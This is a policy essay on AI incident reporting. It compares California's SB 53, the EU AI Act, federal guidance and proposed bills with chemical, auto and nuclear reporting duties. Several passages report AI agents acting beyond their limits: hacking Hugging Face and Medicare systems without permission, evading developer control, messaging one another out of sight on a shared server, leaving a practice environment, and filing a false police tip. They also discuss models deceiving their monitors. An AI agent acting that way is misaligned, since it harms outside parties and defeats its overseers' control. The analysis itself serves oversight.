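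EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004 and settled it in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA described the penalty as the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute. The theoretical maximum was far higher: at $25,000 a day, the rate in force for most of the period, the penalty for withholding a single result from 1981 to 2001 could have exceeded $180 million. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 personal injury claims.

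DuPont did not admit that it had broken the law. It knew that PFOA was in people's blood but maintained that nothing it had found showed the chemical harmed anyone. A company can thus dispute whether a finding must be reported even when the laboratory measurements are clear. An AI developer could similarly accept every transcript behind the virology result but deny that a few good answers would help anyone cause an epidemic.

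The results of EPA's *compliance audit programme* suggest that DuPont's long silence was not an isolated case. In 1991, fourteen years after section 8(e) took effect, EPA offered chemical companies fixed penalties, capped at $1 million per company, if they searched their own files and handed over studies that they should have reported. More than 120 companies signed up and handed over roughly 11,000 studies and reports. Close to 90 of the companies eventually paid a little over $22 million in total, or about $2,000 for each late document.

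The total probably overstates how much dangerous information the companies had been withholding. Once a company reached its ceiling, it could submit more studies at no extra charge, so it had good reason to include doubtful ones. Even so, the record would look good only if most of the backlog had not needed reporting. Most of these companies had a vague legal standard to apply, a large archive and little expectation that EPA would check. They were presumably not hiding anything on the scale of PFOA.

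EPA had trouble with the vague standard too. Companies considering the programme asked when contamination of soil or water was widespread enough to report, and in June 1991 EPA suspended its guidance on this. It proposed new wording in 1993, and many of the 49 companies and industry associations that responded asked for a clearer threshold. By then it was clear that the final guidance would differ too much from the old for EPA to apply it fairly to old files, so EPA cancelled the second half of the programme, which would have covered contamination. It did not issue the final guidance until June 2003. DuPont's drinking water results seem to be the kind of information that the cancelled half was meant to collect.

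An AI regulator might still want to copy the programme. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old test runs in 2026, but no law required other developers to do the same. A one-off audit with modest, predictable penalties would give them a reason to do so before a new duty took full effect.

The General Motors case is harder to explain by vagueness. The company fitted millions of small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting power to the engine and preventing the airbags from inflating. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported that GM had known about the defect for more than a decade. According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, a US government summary of the case, the company admitted only that it failed to disclose the defect from the spring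 of 2012 until about February 2014, when the deadline for doing so was five working days.

NHTSA had looked into the cars before the recall, but the U.S. Department of Transportation says GM did not tell the agency about the defect during those reviews. The recall eventually covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. When Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx announced the penalty, he said, "They had that information, and they told no one" (quoted in Geier 2014, *Fortune*).

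The reporting trigger for vehicles depends on a decision, and GM's internal culture made that decision easy to put off. A 2008 company presentation, made public with the settlement, advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports and to write that a part "does not perform to design". An engineer who followed this advice could accurately describe a dangerous switch without using "defect", the term that mattered most to the regulator.

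The consent order that NHTSA (2014) reached with GM fined the company $35 million for missing the deadline, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. That was about $16 for each car recalled in the United States. Congress has since roughly tripled the maximum, and inflation adjustments have raised it further. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle criminal charges of wire fraud and of concealing the defect from NHTSA, and the U.S. Justice Department required it to accept an independent monitor. Bloomberg (2015) noted that prosecutors charged no individuals.

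By the time of that settlement, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, while Bloomberg and IndustryWeek reported 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. Not all of these can be attributed to late reporting, because some of the crashes happened before GM understood the fault. But a recall in 2012 would have removed many of the switches nearly two years earlier.

The Department of Transportation counted $124.5 million in fines over five years, including GM's, against manufacturers that had failed to report defects promptly. The duty was therefore enforced at least some of the time, but large companies with experienced compliance staff still broke it after three decades.

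The famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary compliance, because a company that reports a faulty heater on time and recalls it causes no scandal. They don't prove that reporting duties fail, but they do suggest that a duty triggered by a company's own finding works badly if the company can delay reaching that finding and expects only a small penalty when someone else reveals the danger.

### How far the comparison holds

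To find lessons for AI, Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classify each system by seven features, including who reports, how far a danger must develop before it has to be reported, and what the recipient does afterwards. Only nuclear power overlaps with the four duties above. Their study is therefore useful mainly for checking whether other reporting systems have the same problems as those duties.

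A reporting system can aim to help others learn from a failure or to hold those responsible accountable. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely do both, because people who fear a fine keep quiet about their mistakes. The four duties above all carry penalties and lean towards accountability, so an AI law modelled on them would probably need a separate voluntary channel for lesser problems, as aviation has.

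People in different roles can report different dangers. In one study of an emergency department, reports by healthcare staff were the most frequent source of newly discovered incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers helped to identify others. Similarly, in the DuPont case, a lawyer brought the PFOA results to EPA. A company's duty to report is therefore a poor reason to close off other sources.

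One objection to applying these industries' reporting rules to AI is that their dangers are physical and their tests are well established. A test can show whether a switch holds its position, but a model may give a dangerous answer once and then refuse the next nine times. Experts may also disagree about whether that answer would have helped anyone cause harm.

This is weaker than it looks as an objection to finding triggers in general, because chemical risk is seldom a yes-or-no question either. Toxicologists infer human danger from rats, cell cultures and small groups of exposed workers, and they often disagree. In its guidance, EPA expects that the evidence "will generally not be conclusive" and asks companies to report it anyway. The consumer product rules go further and let a company deny, in the report itself, that it has found a reportable hazard. An AI developer could likewise report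 the virology result while arguing that it proves very little.

A more serious difference is that AI has few agreed reference points. A nuclear supplier can compare a part with its specification, and EPA can tell companies that contamination below an official limit is not reportable. But two competent laboratories could test the same model's ability to help someone work with viruses and disagree about the result because they asked different questions or used different methods to draw out its abilities. The nearest thing to a specification may be a developer's own published safety framework, which commits it to certain thresholds, but the developer can set those thresholds leniently.

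Responsibility is also less clear. A faulty switch injures people who drive normally, and a toxic chemical harms whoever is exposed to it. The virologist's model would harm people only if someone deliberately misused it and had the materials and skill to succeed. The probability of harm is therefore much harder to estimate, and a developer can honestly arrive at a low estimate by assuming that its filters will work. An AI agent that breaks into a government portal on its own is much more like a defective product.

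AI models also change quickly. A solvent's properties stay the same between the laboratory test and EPA's review, but a developer may retrain a model, add filters or replace it within the 60 days that a nuclear supplier has to evaluate a possible defect. A regulator would need to hear about the danger sooner and would have to accept that the first report might soon be out of date.

The paperwork has been manageable. EPA estimated in 2003 that a first section 8(e) notice took 27 hours to prepare and a follow-up took five. In its *3150-0035 Reporting of Defects + Noncompliance Revised Supporting Statement*, NRC estimated that about 2,000 organisations were subject to its nuclear reporting rules, Part 21, and expected only 355 to submit a report or keep records during the period covered. These figures suggest that requiring companies to report what they find need not overwhelm the regulator,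 though a nuclear component produces far fewer ambiguous test results than a frontier model does.

The four older regimes also send reports to agencies with specialist staff. EPA employs toxicologists and the NRC employs nuclear engineers, who can tell a worrying report from a routine one and know what to ask next. California sends AI incident reports to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. Its work should be easier in one respect, since it would have far fewer companies to learn about than EPA does. But EPA took twelve years to settle what counted as reportable contamination, even though it already understood the field.

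## Deciding what must be reported

Lawmakers now have to define what an AI company must report, as EPA did for the companies it regulates, and their definitions differ widely. California mostly requires a report only after somebody has been hurt, while a bill in Congress would give a company seven days to report that its model could help someone build a weapon. European Union law and US federal guidance fall between these two.

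### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
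- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the injury requirement, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Even then, the developer might be unable to trace the injury to the stolen copy.

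The rule on catastrophic risk probably sets an even higher threshold. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and the model has done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The rule most naturally means that a company must report only harm on that scale, though a lawyer could argue that a smaller harm from the same danger is enough.

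The deception rule is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies only when a model deceives its own developer, not a customer or an outside company. It also excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is sensible, because testers deliberately tempt models to lie and would otherwise have to consider a report each time one did. But companies learn about deception largely through such tests, so the exclusion also keeps much of the early evidence out of required reports. If a model lied to its monitors during an ordinary coding test, the exclusion wouldn't apply, and the company would have to decide whether the lie demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

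In July, two months before it passed, the bill was broader and covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill then also covered loss of control that caused only financial or property damage, and deception that did not increase catastrophic risk. In September the committee listed the changes that had narrowed the bill to address opposition, including one that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Two industry groups still opposed the bill and three more wanted further amendments, while Anthropic supported it. The injury requirement was therefore a concession, and the Legislature could reverse it by restoring wording it has already considered.

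### Why the Hugging Face breach fell short

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's wording largely explains why. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statute's list of catastrophic conduct, but nobody was injured and no reported damage came near $1 billion.

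Only the deception rule leaves room for argument. The agents had left each other messages on a shared server and reached the internet without permission, and some of this went on for weeks. But getting past a barrier does not necessarily mean deceiving the people who built it, and the state would also have had to show that the conduct demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for tests would have been of limited help to OpenAI, because the company was testing the models' hacking ability, not their honesty.

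The answer might well have been different under the July 2025 wording. Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion and replace credentials, and a lawyer could plausibly have argued that the cost of doing so counted as damage to property caused by a loss of control.

California is suing OpenAI over a hack that, according to the state's own officials, fell below the threshold at which the company had to report it to the state. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the hack on the company's lack of safeguards in the lawsuit he filed.

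### The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act covers smaller harms than SB 53 does. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

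- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to one person is enough, and it may be indirect. The list doesn't mention hacking, but the European Commission interprets the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches. That interpretation isn't binding, and a court could reject it. The EU's voluntary code of practice also covers these breaches. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report one.

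Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable, mainly because only some of the models involved had been released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably was not, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

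DIGITAL SME seems to have the better argument about this breach, because a model already on sale is hard to describe as a product in pre-market testing. But the duty to report then depends on which models happened to be in the test. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the same intrusion might have fallen outside the Act.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI over their agents' hacks, which suggests the Office thinks it may have authority over the matter.

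The law is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, although they stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. It filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in the same article. The Commission has made it easier for companies to report when in doubt by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

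### Federal guidance on loss of control

In mid-October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer's description of the guidance, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

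A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies treat attacks by outsiders separately. If a hacker plants instructions on a web page and an AI agent follows them, the hacker is the primary cause and the event is not a control incident.

Under the definition of a control incident, OpenAI would have had something to report in late May, well before the agents reached Hugging Face, because they were already getting onto the internet without permission. Claude's visa applications would probably count too, since the model left its practice environment and used a live government website. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify, because Anthropic had not told the model to avoid submitting forms.

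A definition built around loss of control would not cover the virologist's finding, because it leaves out deliberate misuse. Her model did exactly what she asked, and the danger is that it would do the same for someone who intends harm.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, took a broader view a few days before the guidance appeared, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its work also covers breaches and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agencies' practices remain voluntary, however, so a company does not break a reporting law by ignoring them.

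### Duties that begin with a finding

The Biden administration proposed a finding trigger in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule to carry out the president's executive order on AI. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions, including about red-team test results. Commerce never finalised the rule, and President Trump later revoked the order.

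The proposal's advantage was that a company would not have had to decide whether a result was alarming before disclosing it. But the virologist's model was going on sale in five weeks, so under a quarterly schedule her result could have reached the government after the launch.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed something faster. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" had occurred. This includes:

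- behaviour indicating that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- unauthorised access to model weights, theft of them, or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety;
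- capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons when they otherwise lacked the ability.

A separate clause covers near misses that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent, such as an escape that failed only because an engineer happened to shut the machines down. The Secretary could add other dangers by regulation.

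Like SB 53, the bill excludes some test results, but its exclusion is much narrower. A company could leave out a model's attempt to evade oversight only if a test designed to provoke it was the sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act once deployed. A company that found its model lying in a realistic test would therefore have to explain why the result didn't matter outside the test. The exclusion doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities, so a company would still have to report the virology result even though it came from a test.

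The bill's wording still needs work. The seven-day deadline runs from when the developer knows that activity "has occurred", which suits a theft, but a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't occur on a particular day. The bill should say that the seven days start when the company learns of the capability. Companies would also have plenty of room to dispute phrases such as "could materially enable", although the Secretary would have to issue guidelines, and the words "reasonably believes" would make it harder for companies to delay reporting until they were certain.

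Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a violation could cost a company up to $2 million for each day it continued. In return for reporting, nobody could use the company's report as evidence against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, quotes him as saying the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly" when a high-capability system goes wrong.

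The bill is not close to becoming law. PRIA's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists it as H.R. 9477, introduced but with no roll-call votes. Two Californian Democrats joined as cosponsors in August. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Moran will have to introduce it again. It also has a rival in the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on oversight of frontier AI that, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors from both parties.

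### Five findings compared

The table shows how each trigger applies to five findings a large developer might make, assuming that each scheme covers the developer and its model. The EU column uses the Commission's interpretation of "serious incident".

| Finding | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal guidance (voluntary) | 2024 Commerce proposal (never final) | Moran bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
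| A pre-release test shows that a model can help with a weapon | No: no harm and no deception | No: it has led to none of the listed harms | No: the model followed instructions | Yes: it is a red-team result | Yes, if the help is material and the risk serious |
| An agent enters another company's system and injures nobody | No, unless it also meets the deception test | Disputed: a cybersecurity breach, but perhaps exempt if the model is unreleased | Yes, if nobody told it to and it broke its operator's limits | Only if it happened in a red-team test | Yes: unauthorised access |
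| Monitoring stops an agent's escape | No, unless it meets the deception test | Probably not: no harm followed | Yes, as an incident if the agent had got past a control, otherwise as a near miss | Only if it happened in a red-team test | Yes: a failed attempt to evade oversight counts |
| A thief copies model weights, with no known loss | No: nobody has been injured | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | No: the model was the target and did not act on its own | No: it is not a test result | Yes: theft counts without harm |
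| A researcher warns that monitoring has a blind spot | No: nothing has happened | No: no incident or malfunction has caused harm | Probably not: a weakness is not an event | Only if red-teaming revealed it | Probably not, unless the Secretary adds it |

SB 53 does not clearly require a report in any of the five cases. This gap is hardest to defend for stolen weights, because theft is easy to define, fairly rare and impossible to undo. The federal guidance also leaves out theft, but that is easier to justify because ordinary cybersecurity practice already deals with it. The guidance would very probably apply if the model had copied out its own weights.

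No scheme clearly covers the researcher's warning. Saunders gave the Senate a similar example, in which engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls. The gap matters because companies rely on monitoring to notice everything else in the table. The federal near-miss definition requires an event, but a blind spot in monitoring may exist for months before anything goes unnoticed because of it. Moran's bill comes closer by covering circumstances in which harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it, but a company could say that harm was never likely because nobody had tried to exploit the weakness.

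The nuclear rules start from a part's departure from its specification. An AI law could similarly require a company to report when it confirms that a safeguard described in its published safety framework doesn't work.

### Whether to require reports of near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and their victims. Governments may still have known about the incidents, because companies can report to them confidentially. But California said the best-known breach was below its reporting threshold, so the rules do miss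 serious events.

SB 53's purpose also supports wider triggers. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks to better inform later policy. A trigger that usually requires an injury provides very little of that evidence, and provides it late.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to meet that test than SB 53's. This supports Wiener's view of the reporting threshold, but not necessarily of the whole bill, which would also have required safety measures before training and created a new state agency.

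In August, OpenAI requested a smaller change, asking that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) quotes the company's definition of those incidents, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law.

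This would cover the kind of accident that had just embarrassed OpenAI, and the word "could" might extend it to some failed attempts. It would not cover the virology result, stolen weights or a blind spot in monitoring. It might not cover the compromised OpenAI server either, because the server's security controls belonged to OpenAI, not a third party. It improves on present law for agents that attack outsiders but adds little for other dangers.

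The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that mandatory reports should be limited to specific events with clear thresholds or categories of harm. Near misses, false alarms and other early signs should normally go through voluntary channels. The Forum warns that if the law demands too much, serious reports could get lost among trivial ones, and companies might stop sharing early warnings for fear of triggering a legal duty. Companies would also interpret a vague law differently, so their reports would not be comparable. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly praises SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms.

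The Forum is right that vagueness is a problem. OpenAI's different treatment of the German wiki and RubyGems suggests that an unclear standard can be applied unpredictably, even within one company. But narrowing a trigger does not necessarily make it clearer. A trigger of "any unauthorised copying of model weights" would cover many more cases than SB 53 does, and a company could apply it easily. SB 53's deception rule covers very few cases, yet it requires a company to judge whether a lie demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

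The Forum's reliance on voluntary channels is less convincing. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements. But so far the members share this information with one another, and the Forum is still exploring how to share it with governments. The virology result could therefore reach five competitors but no public authority. The Forum also published its paper in May, before the summer's breaches, and it represents companies that a wider duty would bind.

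Moran's bill would require a report whether monitoring or luck stopped an escape. A sensible compromise would be to require reports only when luck stopped it. When monitoring stops an escape, the company has some evidence that its safeguards work, and a voluntary report may be enough. When luck stops it, the safeguards have failed just as badly as in an accident. The two cases will sometimes be hard to tell apart. In July, OpenAI's staff discovered the compromised server because it had crashed. The crash was lucky, but the staff who investigated it were part of the company's safeguards.

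### A severity line

Some of these disagreements would shrink if the law required reports above a certain level of severity and invited voluntary ones below it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a hub that could take the voluntary reports. Inspired by aviation's confidential reporting system and a public list of software vulnerabilities, the hub would accept reports of confirmed harms and of situations likely to cause harm, including a model's ability to help with weapons.

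The severity threshold is hard to define. If severity means harm that has already happened, all five findings in the table could fall below the threshold, and the design would be little better than SB 53. If it means harm that could happen, every report depends on the company's own estimate of the danger, and companies can be slow to reach conclusions they would rather avoid, as General Motors was.

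A better line would use facts that an inspector could check. A company would have to report if:

- its agent entered or altered an outside party's systems without permission;
- an outsider obtained a model's weights, or the model copied them out;
- a test result crossed a danger threshold in the company's published safety framework;
- the company confirmed that a safeguard described in that framework did not work.

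Under these rules, a company would have to report the intrusion and the stolen weights. It would also have to report the virology result if it crossed the company's threshold. Reporting an escape that monitoring stopped in time would normally be voluntary. Reporting the researcher's warning would be voluntary until the company confirmed the weakness, so the law would also need to stop the company from delaying that check indefinitely.

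The line also gives reasonable results for most of the 2026 incidents. The breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare would have required reports, while the failed attempt to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would not. OpenAI might have had to report the compromised server before the agents reached Hugging Face, if its framework relied on keeping the test environment sealed. The false police tip would be hard to classify, because the model used a form open to anyone. Drafters could cover it by adding false statements to public authorities to the list.

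The weakest part is the company's own framework. A developer could set a high threshold for biological risk, or describe its safeguards so loosely that no one could show that any had failed. The regulator would therefore need to set minimum thresholds for the most serious dangers, starting with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. No list will anticipate every danger, so the law should also include a general duty, like the one for chemicals, to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model presents a substantial risk of mass harm. That clause would be vague, but companies would need it only for findings that the more precise rules had missed.

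The voluntary tier would be useful mainly for spotting patterns. A regulator may learn very little from one blocked escape, but similar ones at four companies would suggest a common weakness. The companies' record in 2026 gives little reason to expect full or prompt voluntary reporting, so the tier would be poorly suited to anything that requires quick action. If the voluntary reports showed that one kind of near miss kept recurring, the regulator should be able to make reporting it mandatory without a new statute.

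## Moving a finding from an employee to the person who must report it

Every trigger applies to the company, but the first person to know of a danger is usually an employee with no authority to report on the company's behalf. The virologist's result went no further than one manager. To get it to a regulator, someone would have had to receive it, preserve the evidence, judge how serious it was and take it to a person who could decide whether to report it. The company would also have needed to answer her and record any decision not to report. None of the three state laws sets out all of these steps, so companies design most of the procedure themselves.

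### From intake to a recorded decision

A small team that does not answer to whoever is launching the model should receive the warnings. Employees would more naturally go to their manager first, and the manager will often understand the result better, but the virologist's manager also had to meet a launch date. A hotline allows anonymity, though the person answering it may not be able to tell a dangerous laboratory protocol from a harmless one. A company can offer all of these routes if it records every warning, including test results and monitoring alerts, with a date and a number in one register. A nearly empty register at a company that runs tests every day suggests that warnings are going elsewhere.

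The intake team should secure the evidence the same day. For the virology result, that means the exact questions and answers, the model version and its settings. The engineers who run the test systems will have to make the copy, but other people should hold one too, because the problem may lie in the engineers' own work. Relying on ordinary logs is easier, but it fails if someone deletes them. The company discovers the loss when a second tester can't reproduce the result and nobody knows whether the model has changed. Companies that have signed the code of practice under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act promise to keep descriptions of their model evaluations, with results, for at least ten years after launch, but these descriptions are a poor substitute for the transcripts.

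The first assessment should take a few days and determine whether the company might have to report the finding if it is true. That takes someone who knows the subject and someone who knows the reporting rules. A single triage officer would be faster. If the company's only virologist raised the concern, it may need an outside expert. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have answered a different question. They established where an alert came from, but apparently not what the agents were doing. An assessment that records the cause of a warning but not the danger has probably failed in the same way, particularly if a similar warning arrives a week later.

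If a finding might have to be reported, the head of intake should automatically take it to an executive who does not run research or products. Whoever can pause the test or launch should be told at the same time, because a report does not by itself make anything safer. Sending the finding up through the line of managers adds useful context but gives each of them a chance to stop it, so they should be able to comment on it but not veto it. A dated record of each escalation would reveal breakdowns. It would show, for example, whether OpenAI's chief executive knew about the Medicare intrusion when he met Australia's acting prime minister in September.

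The executive then decides whether to report, after hearing from the scientists and the lawyers. Some companies will prefer a committee, which brings in more expertise but can put off a decision indefinitely. Such a committee should need a majority to withhold a report, not to file one. Cases that stay "under review" until after the launch are the clearest sign that the process is failing.

Whatever the decision, the intake team should give the employee a written answer with reasons. Only acknowledging her concern protects confidential details but doesn't tell her whether anyone acted. If the company decides not to report, it should also tell her that she may go to the regulator herself, as the guidance for the chemical industry requires. Employees who raise the same concern twice, or go outside the company before raising it internally, have probably stopped expecting a useful answer.

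An executive who decides not to report a finding should keep a separate record of the facts known at the time, the reasons, any dissent, and what evidence would reopen the case, such as a second laboratory repeating the result. One line is enough for trivial cases. Nuclear suppliers must keep such evaluations for inspectors. Signatories of the EU code must be able to show the European Commission's AI Office their key decisions on risk, but they may compile the information when the Office asks, so they could write the reasons afterwards. Identical wording across many records suggests that nobody is considering each case individually.

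### What the law requires inside the company

California's SB 53 covers the beginning of this procedure and parts of the middle. It requires each large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

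These intervals are long compared with a product launch schedule. If the virologist used the channel on the day of her test, her first monthly update could arrive on day 30, five days before the model went on sale. The directors might not see her report for three months, by which time customers would have had the model for nearly eight weeks.

More importantly, no step requires the company to forward a well-founded concern to the regulator. The company could investigate the virologist's report, conclude that she was right, tell her so, inform its directors and still send nothing to the regulator. LawAI counts the monthly update as a strength partly because an employee who finds the company's response inadequate can then report the concern outside the company.

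LawAI also points out that the Act does not explain what makes a process "reasonable" and sets no confidentiality policy for it. Companies can probably work out who sent many of the anonymous reports, and the Act does not explicitly forbid them to try. Anonymity would do little to protect the virologist if she were the only person on her team who knew how to grow a virus. LawAI puts the state's fine for breaking its whistleblower rules at only $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident.

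A short amendment could supply the missing step. It would require the company, within a fixed time after the first assessment, either to report the danger or to record why it had not, and to tell the employee which it had done. A willing company could already bind itself, because SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance and incident response in its published safety framework and to comply with that framework. A promise in the framework to forward serious concerns would be enforceable, although the company could later delete it if it published a justification within 30 days.

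The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to provide this channel from 1 January 2027, in wording copied almost exactly from California's law. California also requires the monthly updates and quarterly disclosures, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as going beyond California's approach. The article notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

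Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028, which must assess a developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry them out. This could reveal a whistleblower channel that doesn't work in practice. But as METR explains in its comparison of the laws, the audit checks compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The whistleblower channel is in a different section, so an auditor might examine it only briefly.

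The EU code focuses more on whether people use the channel. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that staff actively use and the company acts on. A signatory doesn't have to adopt any particular example, so the commitment is hard to enforce. Still, a regulator would learn more from an anonymous survey than from a copy of the policy.

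The code also comes closer than the state laws to requiring companies to forward findings. By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The virology result should therefore reach the Office by launch day, unless the company dismissed it as irrelevant. If a later discovery materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must update the report within a "reasonable" time and share the update within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has received the company's own approvals, so an executive who delays approval also delays the five-day deadline.

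### What the companies promise their staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) lets anyone working for the company take a safety concern to its compliance team or to an "Integrity Line" that accepts anonymous reports. Its examples of concerns include weak safeguards and emerging risks from new capabilities, so the virologist's result would qualify. The compliance team reviews the concern with subject experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. The team may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision.

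That last option could easily end the virologist's case, since the company could describe keeping the launch date as a business decision made with the right people involved. OpenAI does not consider the review a formal investigation, and no step in it leads to a regulator, although staff are free to report outside without telling the company. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and provide an update within 30 days, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns.

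The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, considers OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no explicit commitment to SB 53's monthly updates or its quarterly reports to officers and directors, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees can't count on it from the policy alone.

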